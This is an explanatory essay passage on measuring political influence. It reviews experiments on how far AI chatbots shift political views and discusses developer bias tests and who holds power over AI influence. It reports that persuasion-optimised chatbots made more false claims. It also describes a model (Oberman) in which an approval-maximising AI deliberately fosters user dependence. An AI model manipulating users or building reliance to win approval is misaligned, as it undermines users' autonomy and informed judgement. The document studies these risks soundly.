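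To show how extra input could make up for inequality, Estlund supposes that each additional unit closes a constant fraction $F$ of the gap between the procedure's current quality and infallibility. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and starts at $q_0$, then after $n$ more units it is

$$q_n=1-(1-q_0)(1-F)^n$$

Suppose inequality lowers quality from 0.6 to 0.5, and $F$ is 0.1. Two extra units raise quality to 0.595, and a third raises it to about 0.636, above the equal arrangement's 0.6. Estlund presents all this as assumptions, and nobody knows the right value of $F$.

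The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that additional political speech is worth much. He thought American campaign advertising was so repetitive and negative that stricter spending limits would deprive voters of little information. Estlund replies that repetition helps people learn and that negative claims can be informative. He adds that even if the largest campaigns waste some money, cutting them to the size of the smallest would probably lose something useful.

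To people who find unequal influence unfair, he points out that nobody becomes less articulate because someone else becomes more so. But when two people compete for the same votes, an improvement in one person's arguments can still reduce the other's chance of winning.

Estlund argues only against the claim that wealth and rank should not affect political influence, and he accepts that very unequal influence lets people slant decisions in their own favour. He also refuses to justify inequality on the grounds that some citizens are wiser than others, because reasonable people would always dispute who is wiser. His model therefore assigns value to input regardless of who supplies it, and it makes no separate allowance for whether a given minute of speech is honest. But 20 minutes of misleading talk could easily leave a committee worse informed than two minutes of it.

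### Testing a selective speaker

Pettit needs a way to recognise deception, Méndez needs to know which contributions are useful, and Estlund's extra minutes help only if they inform people. One could require speakers to say only true things, to disclose their aims, to change people's views only in ways that those people would endorse on reflection, or to give opponents a chance to answer. The same speech can meet some of these requirements and fail others.

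Suppose David, who owns a bicycle shop on the street, addresses the committee instead of Anna. He knows of eight equally good studies of street closures. Shops' sales rose in three and fell in five. He describes the three favourable studies accurately and doesn't mention the rest. Ben cares only about the shops, and will vote for the closure if he thinks it more likely than not to help them. Before the meeting he puts the probability at 50%, so he would vote no.

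Suppose also that a study finds a rise with probability 0.6 if closures generally help shops and 0.4 if they generally harm them. Each study that finds a rise then multiplies the odds that closures help by 1.5, and each study that finds a fall divides them by 1.5.

| What Ben learns | Probability that the closure helps | Ben's vote |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50% | no |
| the three rises, taken at face value | 77% | yes |
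| the three rises, and that David searched eight studies for them | 58% | yes |
| all eight results | 31% | no |

The 58% reflects how easy David's search was, which makes his success only weak evidence that closures help shops. The probability of finding at least three rises among eight studies is 0.95 if closures help shops, and 0.68 even if they harm them.

Everything David said was true, so he passes the truthfulness test, but he left Ben at 77% when the full evidence supports 31%. Requiring the whole truth would be too strict, because no speaker can mention everything. Even Anna gave figures from just one street. The test has to rule out misleading omissions, and someone has to judge which omissions are misleading. If the five unfavourable studies had all been about motorways, David could reasonably have left them out.

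Disclosure has limited value. If David says that he owns a bicycle shop and wants the street closed, Ben may become more cautious, but he still doesn't know how many studies David left out. Even if David admits that he searched eight studies for favourable results, Ben ends up at 58% and votes yes. It is also unclear which aims David has to disclose, since he might expect more customers and also sincerely believe that the closure would benefit the whole town.

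Whether Ben would endorse his change of mind depends on what he knows when he reflects. If someone asks him a month later, before he has seen the other studies, he may be grateful to David. After reading all eight studies, he would probably feel misled. Or he might now support the closure because it makes children safer, and so endorse his new view but not the way David led him to it. Someone has to decide how much Ben must know when he reflects, and whether he must endorse the view or how he reached it. One could instead compare his change of mind with the changes that follow organised deliberation, a standard that the benchmark DeliberationBench applies to AI systems. Whoever chose the materials for the deliberation would then make part of the judgement.

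An opponent who knew the five unfavourable studies could bring Ben down to 31% and change his vote back. But a right to reply does little good if she has never heard of the studies, or if she gets two minutes after David has spoken for twenty. Deciding whether her chance was fair means settling the same questions about time, money and skill that arise for equal opportunity. Replies can also mislead. If she invented a ninth study that showed a disaster, a good argument might not survive her reply.

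David changed one vote whether or not he passes these tests. We cannot tell from that number what David left out, whether the omission mattered, or what Ben would have thought if he had known about it.

### Reporting influence and its quality separately

Researchers could still keep the count. They could report a speaker's total influence first, and then the share of it that passes each test. Suppose that David's speech is to go out to a large number of residents. Researchers randomly assign the residents to different conditions, with and without the speech, and ask whether they support the closure. The figures here are invented:

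| Condition | Support without the speech | Support with it | David's influence | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| speech as David gave it | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 100% |
| any false statements removed | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 100% |
| aims and method of selection disclosed | 40% | 54% | 14 points | 70% |
| residents read all eight studies and reconsider | 30% | 34% | 4 points | 20% |
| an opponent answers | 34% | 42% | 8 points | 40% |

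Each condition needs its own comparison group. The opponent's arguments reduce support from 40% to 34% among people who never heard David, so comparing the final 42% with the original 40% would underestimate the effect of his speech. Reading all eight studies is only one way to reflect, and other researchers might prefer to ask residents directly whether they endorse the change.

The shares don't add up to 100%, because the same influence can pass several tests. A share can exceed 100% if disclosure makes a speaker seem more trustworthy, and it can be negative if people turn against him when they learn what he left out. To measure how much influence passes all the tests, researchers would need another condition that combines the tests.

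Combining these results into one number would require deciding how much each test matters. The average of David's four test shares is 57.5%, while the lowest is 20%. Someone who regards all persuasion as power can use the total of 20 points. Someone who follows Pettit will want to know how much of that total depended on deceiving people, and someone who agrees with Estlund will care most about what remains when people have all the evidence. Separate figures let readers who disagree about the tests use the same results.

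These shares describe the speech David gave and may be a poor guide to what he could achieve if his speech had to pass the tests. After residents had read all eight studies, his speech accounted for a shift of only 4 points. If he had told them about all eight studies himself and then argued that the closure would protect children, he might have moved them by 12 points. To measure his capacity for fair persuasion, researchers would have to let him write the best speech he could within the rules.

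## How far AI systems change users' political views

Researchers have tested chatbots much as one could test David's speech, by randomly assigning people to discuss an issue with a chatbot or not. In the two largest studies below, they also told the chatbot which side to take. Those two studies show what a chatbot can do for someone who wants to change minds, but they may be a poor guide to what happens when a user merely asks to discuss an issue. Measuring that requires a separate experiment.

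### Chatbots with a side to argue

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. According to their July 2025 preprint, the three experiments had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants, all UK adults recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

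Participants rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, and then rated the statements again. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so an effect of 10 means the group the model tried to persuade ended up, on average, 10 points closer to the model's position.

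Across everything Hackenburg and colleagues tried, the average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who disagreed with the chatbot at the start. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word text by the same model. Earlier in 2025, Argyle, Busby and colleagues had reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found the advantage of conversation with two different models and very large samples, so it is hard to dismiss, but its size may depend on how the conversation goes.

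They also compared several ways to make a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Effect before the change | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| selecting the most persuasive reply, open-source models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| a prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
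| tailoring arguments to the individual | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. According to the preprint, this raised the effect of a small Llama model, which anyone can download and run cheaply, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

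The small gain from tailoring is surprising because much public worry about AI persuasion concerns messages that exploit what a campaign knows about each voter. Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model to shape its behaviour, made a bigger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the two were probably the same size. Based on the researchers' trend line, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.2 points.

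### More persuasive and less accurate

The most persuasive of the eight prompts told the model to supply facts and evidence. Prompts that told it to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, or to imitate the patient listening of "deep canvassing", did worse than one that just told it to be as persuasive as it could. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims directly, so other features of the prompts may explain part of this association.

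A language model with access to web search rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But most of what made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When prompted to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The prompt to use facts therefore gave people roughly 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones per conversation, instead of at most about 8 and 2.

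It isn't clear that the false claims helped persuade people. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that inaccurate ones made a conversation more persuasive. Telling one model to make up information did not significantly change how persuasive it was, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) reports that David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects the errors occur because a chatbot under pressure to produce more and more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts to fabricate.

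Finally, the researchers estimated that a chatbot with the best combination of model, prompt, reply selection and tailoring would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate. That is about seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

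These figures come from rating each claim separately. David would score perfectly, because each of his three studies was real. Rand makes the same point about chatbots, whose accurate claims can still mislead because of what they omit. So the accuracy scores measure how much of what a chatbot said was false, but not how much of its influence would survive if people saw all the evidence.

### Candidates and ballot questions

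In the same month, *Nature* published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), in which participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a presidential or prime-ministerial candidate. The candidates were Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in the United States, Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki in Poland. Participants rated their preference between their country's two candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

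The main analysis compared people who talked to chatbots arguing for opposing sides. This is close to the measure of persuasive capacity suggested for Ben, which also compares the effects of opposing arguments. In Canada and Poland, some chatbots also had instructions to avoid facts and evidence.

| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups | Gap when chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
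| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

These gaps aren't directly comparable with the *Science* results, which measure the effect of one chatbot against no persuasion. If two chatbots each move people five points in opposite directions, the gap between the two groups is ten points. For the American experiment, Waldron reports that when the chatbots discussed policy, the pro-Harris one moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

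American voters' preferences were more settled. The statistical model, which is based mainly on people's earlier preference, accounts for 94% of the variation in their later preference in the American data, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. Lin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts referendum about legalising psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without strong views, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for legalisation ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. List and his co-authors similarly found that, in deliberative polls, preferences changed more on issues to which the public had paid little attention. How far a chatbot can change people's views therefore depends partly on the audience and the issue.

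How far people move also seems to depend on trust. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian data, general trust in AI was the best predictor of how far a person would move, and people with more trust moved further. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people perceived it as politically biased. Both results suggest that the weight people give to a chatbot's view can change, unlike the constant weights in DeGroot's model.

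The American chatbot's claims were 22.5 points less accurate, on a 100-point scale, when it argued for Trump than when it argued for Harris. Claims for the more right-wing candidate were about five points less accurate in Canada and about six points less accurate in Poland. Another AI model, which could itself be politically biased, did the fact-checking, but a panel with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans tended to agree with its verdicts on all 80 statements they saw. In the referendum experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sides.

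In the Canadian results, chatbots that avoided facts were less persuasive and, on average, about five points less accurate. This also complicates the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, because making a chatbot less persuasive does not always make it more accurate.

### How long the changes last

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their first experiment again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. If a conversation had initially moved people nine points, they would still be between three and four points closer to the chatbot's side.

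Lin and colleagues followed up their American participants more than a month later. In the analysis they had registered in advance, 34% of the immediate change in candidate preference remained, so someone who had moved ten points during the conversation would, on average, still be 3.4 points from where she started. About 16% of participants didn't return, and the estimate falls to 25% if all of them are assumed to have gone back to their original views.

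The other method compares people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot with people who talked to the pro-Trump one. About 26% of the original gap between them remained, which was less than one point on the 100-point scale and too small to distinguish from zero. Lin and colleagues argue that this comparison is too insensitive once an effect has faded. In 400 simulated scenarios where part of the effect persisted, it gave a statistically significant result in 41%, and their preferred method did in 85%.

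That is a good reason not to read the result as proof that nothing lasted. But the two methods measure different things. A person's rating can change during a conversation for reasons unrelated to which candidate the chatbot supported. Perhaps the survey made her think harder about the election. Such a change might well last, and it would count towards the 34% even though the chatbot's arguments didn't cause it. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem because people were assigned to the chatbots at random.

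The follow-up results for voting intentions are also mixed. A month later, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely than the other group to say they would vote for Harris, but the share who said they would vote for Trump did not differ. Lin and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and the true difference for Harris could be anywhere from 0.4 to 5.5 points.

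The *Science* result is therefore the firmer evidence that some of the change lasts at least a month, but it covers only one model and British policy issues. It doesn't show whether regular conversations on the same subject would renew the effect or whether people would tire of the arguments.

### Chatbots asked only to discuss

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, studied the effect of chatbots that had not been told to persuade. They randomly assigned 4,088 American participants to one of six models: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Each participant got one of 12 topics, together covering 65 policy proposals on taxes, benefits, elections, energy and the regulation of chatbots. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for an average of ten minutes. The rest, the control group,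 talked to the model about travel.

Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the discussion. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points for the proposals on general US policy and 1.30 points for those about chatbots. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views.

On a 100-point scale, 0.94 becomes 9.4, the same as the average effect in the *Science* study, but the two numbers measure different things. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much further people moved towards the chatbot's side than the control group did. Hewitt and colleagues' figure is the average size of each person's change in either direction, without subtracting any change in the control group. If one person moves up a point and another moves down a point, the average size of the change is 1, although the group's average hasn't moved. The figure also includes noise,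 such as when someone answers 5 and then 6 ten minutes later without really having changed her mind.

Views shifted significantly more in the discussion group than in the control group, though Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts as modest compared with those from AI systems instructed to persuade. They found no overall difference in how the six models affected people's views, but participants liked some models much better than others. Participants rated DeepSeek's replies as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5's lower on most of these measures.

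The study's main purpose was to compare these changes with those in four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, in which people had considered the same proposals. For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues calculated the average change after talking to a chatbot and the average change in the poll. The two were positively associated, both for general US policy (p = 0.02) and for policy on chatbots (p = 0.01). So where deliberation had raised support for a proposal, talking to a chatbot tended to raise it too. The association also held within political parties.

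The control group showed no significant association, which suggests that discussing the topic mattered, and that using a chatbot or answering the questions twice was not enough. But the control group had only about 1,000 people spread over 12 topics, so its averages are noisier than those of the roughly 3,000 people who discussed the proposals, and that noise could hide an association.

### Why resemblance to a deliberative poll is informative

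People who disagree about taxes will also disagree about whether a chatbot should make its users more favourable to taxes. They may still accept a deliberative poll as a standard, because it lets people hear both sides fairly without prescribing what they should conclude. If a chatbot moved people in the opposite direction from such a poll on many issues, that would be a good reason to look for bias or manipulation. Hewitt and colleagues would be especially worried if the differences benefited the company behind the model.

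A match is harder to interpret, because very different processes can produce the same average. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8:

| | Ratings afterwards | Average change | Distance between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| after deliberation | 4, 6, 8 | +1 | 4 (down from 6) |
| after talking to a chatbot | 2, 6, 10 | +1 | 8 (up from 6) |

The average rises by one point in both cases, but deliberation brings the sceptic closer to the others, while the chatbot makes the enthusiast more enthusiastic.

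In the experiment, talking to chatbots may have moved users' views further apart. The polls had reduced the standard deviation of views on a typical proposal by 0.13 points. After conversations with chatbots, it rose by 0.11 points for general US policy and 0.10 for policy on chatbots. The polls had also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a stranger from the other party to tell users what they want to hear. They did not test this explanation. The rise in standard deviation did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so discussing politics with a chatbot may not have caused it.

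Even if a chatbot's effect on users' views matched a deliberative poll's in both average and spread, that wouldn't show that users had weighed the arguments. A chatbot that gave only the reasons for whichever side informed people usually favour would often push users in the same direction as a deliberative poll. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to read the conversations, or give users the missing arguments and see whether they kept their new views.

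Hewitt and colleagues caution that their benchmark has limits. Someone has to choose the briefing materials for a deliberative poll, and no choice is free of bias. The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the participants were American. Polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A chatbot could sometimes do better than the poll, for instance by providing an important fact the organisers missed. For these reasons, they recommend investigating large differences case by case and advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

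### From stated views to votes

All these experiments rely on what people say in surveys. The closest measure to actual votes comes from Lin and colleagues, who asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, talking to the pro-Harris chatbot rather than the pro-Trump one raised the share who said they would vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points, compared with equivalent increases of 8.4 points for Carney and 9.5 for Trzaskowski. When the chatbot supported the candidate they already preferred, American participants also became about two points more likely to say they would vote, although most of them had put their chance of voting at 100% beforehand.

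Participants gave these answers minutes after a conversation with a single advocate. By election day, some of the effect will have faded and voters will have heard from friends, the news and the other side. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the effects might differ in a real campaign. They might be smaller, because few people would choose to argue with a campaign's chatbot for nine minutes, or larger, if users did not realise that the chatbot favoured a side and were less on their guard.

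The number of people who have such conversations matters as much as the size of the effect. If 5% of American voters talked to a pro-Harris chatbot and 5% to a pro-Trump one, the effects on the result would largely cancel out. If only the Harris campaign had a chatbot, and it raised her support by two points among the 5% who used it, her share of the total vote would rise by 0.1 points, which could decide only an extremely close election. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will keep having demanding political conversations with AI systems outside a survey. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and that politics is among the things they discuss. The discussion experiment is more relevant to this much larger audience, but it did not include questions about votes for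 candidates.

By October 2026, developers had also released successors to all six models in DeliberationBench and to the most advanced models in the *Science* study, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Newer models may well be more persuasive. The June 2026 study found that AI systems could out-persuade elite competitive debaters in text conversations. But more capable models are not always more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o changed people's views more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 did, though both were probably much larger. A developer's choices in post-training can make a new model more or less persuasive than the last, and users would have no easy way to tell.

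## Whose power an AI system's influence is

The town puts a chatbot on its website, and Ben asks it about closing the street. By the end of the conversation, his support for the closure has risen from 30 to 40 out of 100. A randomised experiment could show that such conversations cause such changes, but it wouldn't show whose power this is. The power could belong to the developer that trained the model, the operator that offers it to the public and writes its instructions (here, the town), the user who chooses what to ask, or the system itself.

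### Changing one party's choice at a time

The D-measure finds a voter's influence by switching her vote and following the consequences. One can treat the four parties in the same way, and ask whether Ben's view would have been different if a given party had chosen differently. These figures are invented:

| Party | What it did | What it might have done | Ben's support in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
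| developer | trained the model to cover both sides | trained it to favour motorists | 32 |
| operator | asked for a neutral summary | told it to argue for the closure | 50 |
| user | asked for the pros and cons | asked only about lost parking | 33 |
| system | gave one of several likely answers | gave another of them | 39 |

The last difference is small because the training, instructions and question stay the same, so only the randomness in how the model picks its words can change the answer.

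The experiments are most informative about operators. In the two large studies of instructed persuasion, the researchers acted as operators, and their instructions determined whether a chatbot was pro-Carney or pro-Poilievre. Developers' choices also matter, since one version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than another at the same task.

The parties' effects can't simply be added together, because a developer also decides what operators can do. If the town's instruction to argue for the closure would move Ben by ten points, and the developer could have trained the model to refuse such instructions, either could have prevented the same ten-point shift. Anthropic, for example, has trained its Claude models not to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". But a footnote in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that customers who build services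 on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic can therefore limit the power those customers have over their users' views.

Whether the system itself can hold power is more controversial. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, argues that persuading someone requires an intention. He assumes that AI systems have none, so he treats them as a persuasive technology, like radio or television, and their user as the persuader. This view fits cases where someone instructs a system to persuade, but it would fit less well if the system pursued an aim that no developer, operator or user had given it. One could test for such an aim by changing the circumstances, for example by rebutting the system's usual arguments, and checking whether it found new ones that led users to the same conclusion. If it did, it would make sense to say that the system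 holds power, whatever one thinks about its inner life.

### Influence that nobody intended

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, warned that AI systems may persuade people even if nobody designed them to. Suppose a model was trained on more text by motorists than by cyclists, so its answers lean slightly against street closures. If those answers change users' views, the developer has caused the change without exercising power, just as the man whose wallet attracts a thief causes the theft without exercising power.

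The developer can still have power if it could remove or reverse the slant. That power depends on the range of views the developer could produce in users, which may have little to do with the size of the accidental slant. A company whose model doesn't shift users' views on average might be able to shift them ten points in either direction by retraining it. Once a company discovers a slant it could correct, leaving it in place is also a choice. This is one reason to want developers to test for political bias.

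### What developers say about political even-handedness

Two large developers published such tests in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A version of GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults:

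- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

On a bias scale from 0 to 1, the worst scores for two older models, GPT-4o and o3, were 0.107 and 0.138. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most, so a user's wording accounts for part of the slant in the answer.

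OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses show signs of political bias. This figure is less reassuring than it looks because it is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests for help, with each pair covering the same topic from opposing political perspectives, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the two answers were equally helpful. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The models' settings differed, which may have affected the ranking. For example, the Claude models had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

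It is awkward for a company to use its own model as a grader, but GPT-5 agreed with that model on 92% of the pairs in a check. Human raters in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models' grades differed most for Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted neutral-sounding replies that didn't do what the user had asked.

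A model can get a perfect score on this test by being equally one-sided for everyone. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% and 35% of their answers, so a user who asks for one side's case will often get only that. The score also falls whichever side gets the worse answer, so it doesn't show whether a model's failures favour one party. Both tests grade only what a model writes, so they don't measure whether anyone's views changed.

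Other parties can influence these settings too. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic published its results as the Trump administration intensified a campaign against "woke AI". If a government can get a developer to change how its model discusses politics, the government has some of the power over users' views. Website publishers also have some influence when a model searches the web, because its answers then depend partly on the sites it finds. In an April 2026 update on the US midterm elections, Anthropic reported that two newer Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions on matters such as candidates and polling.

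### Why a common source matters

If 10% of voters use a chatbot that makes them 3 percentage points more likely to vote for a party, that party's support in the whole electorate rises by 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 points. If those votes come from its only rival, the party's lead grows by 0.6 points.

If 100 equally persuasive human persuaders divided the chatbot's voters among themselves, each would reach 0.1% of the electorate and shift the total by 0.003 points. If each picked a party by tossing a coin, most of their effects would cancel out. The typical net shift would be about 0.003 × √100 = 0.03 points, a tenth of the chatbot's effect. With 10,000 persuaders, it would be about 0.003 points. The chatbot's effect is larger because its slant favors the same party in every conversation.

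Real persuaders don't pick sides at random. If 60 of the 100 favoured one party, they would shift the electorate by 0.06 points, and if they all took their arguments from the same newspaper, they might shift it as much as the chatbot. Having several chatbots doesn't guarantee variety either, since their developers may train them on similar text. DeliberationBench found no overall difference between its six models, which could mean that none of them had much of a slant or that they all had the same one.

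The effect also depends on when people talk to the chatbot. If 40% of the change survives for a month, roughly as in the British study, a conversation a month before the election shifts the electorate by 0.12 points instead of 0.3. Monthly conversations could make up for the fading if later ones work as well as the first. If each added 3 points and 40% of the accumulated effect lasted until the next, users' total shift just after a conversation would approach 3 / (1 − 0.4) = 5 points, and the electorate's 0.5.

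Counter-persuasion can reduce the effect. If a second chatbot moved another 10% of voters 2 points the other way, the net shift would be 0.1 points. But opponents have to know about a slant before they can answer it. They can watch a campaign's television advert and reply, but chatbot conversations are private, and a user is unlikely to notice a 3-point change in herself.

### A few suppliers of arguments

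McKenna's main concern is who supplies the arguments people use. Few of us can think of all the arguments on an issue ourselves, so we depend on what he calls the "marketplace of arguments", where friends, the media, universities and think tanks provide them. We think better when this marketplace contains a fair sample of the arguments on each side.

He sees two ways in which persuasive AI could distort it. Producing arguments takes people time and effort, but a company with a capable model can produce huge numbers of them within minutes, and the quantity can make up for any loss of quality. Very few companies can afford to build such a model. Together, these facts could let a few companies determine which arguments most people encounter. They could unbalance public debate even if they meant well and each argument was good, just as David misled Ben with three accurate studies.

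One objection is that users can get the same model to argue for almost any position. McKenna compares such models to the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught people to argue for either side. A curious user could therefore get a wider range of arguments from one chatbot than from her friends. But this only helps people who ask for the other side, and the developer still limits what the model will argue.

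The barriers to entry may also be lower than McKenna suggests. A campaign could cheaply run a small model like the Llama one that matched GPT-4o, but it would still need voters to talk to it. Companies with hundreds of millions of regular users already have an audience, which is harder to build than the ability to write arguments.

McKenna also doubts that AI will become much more persuasive than people, because people are good at noticing when a source may be untrustworthy. The finding that AI systems can out-persuade elite debaters weakens this part of his case, but not his argument about concentration, which requires only that AI systems be about as persuasive as people and much cheaper.

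### What a government might do with cheap persuasion

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models the choices of an "elite" that governs and can pay to change public opinion. The model works as follows:

1. In each period, the elite wants one of two policies. Which one it wants depends on circumstances, which may change by the next period.
2. It can enact the policy only with majority support. If the public is split exactly in half, it can enact either policy.
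3. It can pay to raise or lower the share of people who support a policy. Large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones.
4. The resulting level of support carries over to the next period.

In the last period, the elite does nothing if the majority already agrees with it. Otherwise, it moves support just to 50%, unless this costs more than the policy is worth. In earlier periods, it also considers what it might want later, which gives it a reason to keep the public divided.

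For example, suppose there are two periods, getting its way is worth 1 to the elite in each, and the elite is equally likely to want either policy in the second. Changing support by a fraction $x$ of the public costs $25x^2$, so a change of 20 percentage points costs 1. At the start, 70% of the public supports the elite's preferred policy. If the elite does nothing and then changes its mind, moving support to 50% will cost as much as the policy is worth, so its expected loss is 0.5. If it instead lowers support to about 63% now, it pays 0.11 and has an even chance of paying another 0.44 later, so its expected loss is about 0.33. The elite therefore does better by spending money to weaken support for a policy it currently favours.

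When persuasion is cheaper, shifting public opinion is worthwhile for the elite in more cases. If 90% of the public agrees with the elite and changing opinion by $x$ costs $25x^2$, the elite leaves opinion alone. If the cost falls to $4x^2$, the elite lowers support to 77%. Over many periods, cheaper persuasion brings the public to an even split faster.

This result can reverse if a rival elite with opposite preferences governs in the second period. An evenly split public is then a liability for the first elite, because the rival can win it over for almost nothing. At the higher cost, the rival won't pay to shift opinion by 20 points or more, so the first elite may prefer to leave support at 70% or 30%, which Kunievsky calls "semi-lock" positions. At the lower cost, the rival would pay for a shift of almost 50 points, so only unanimity is safe. If persuasion becomes cheaper still, no position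 is safe. In simulations over many periods, high costs can keep opinion cohesive, and low costs push it towards an even split.

Kunievsky has no data on real governments, and the model leaves out anyone besides the elite who might persuade the public. It also equates polarisation with an even split, although people can be evenly split on an issue without feeling strongly about it. Still, the model shows clearly why a measure of power can't treat preferences as fixed when an elite can shape them. A voter is most likely to be pivotal when the public is evenly split, so a measure based on pivotal votes would give citizens their highest scores just when the elite can steer them most easily.

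### Influence that grows with use

Burtell and Woodside expected AI systems to become more persuasive as they formed ongoing relationships with users. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models one way this could happen. A driver asks an assistant for directions and checks them at first. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't reconstruct the route on her own. Her goals haven't changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

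In the model, $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice at time $t$. It changes with each message:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is how strongly the message builds reliance, and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0, a person who starts out independent follows the advice 63% of the time after 100 such messages.

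Oberman then asks when a system that maximises users' approval would build reliance on purpose. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more dependent. In the main example, the second option lowers approval by 0.1 units immediately but raises it by 0.01 in every later round, because people who rely on the system question it less. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, building reliance in the first round adds 0.097 units later, which is less than the 0.1 lost. In a session of 16 rounds, it adds 0.102, so the best strategy is to build reliance in the first round.

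A test of single answers before launch would miss this harm because it comes from the sequence of answers. Oberman considers two remedies. A cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but it doesn't undo the effects of advice she has already followed. Erasing the system's influence at short intervals, as if each session were the first, removes the incentive to build reliance. Both remedies also sacrifice some useful help. The developer or operator usually controls session length, memory and what the training rewards. This control is what matters for attribution, because either could have prevented users from becoming dependent, even if neither intended it.

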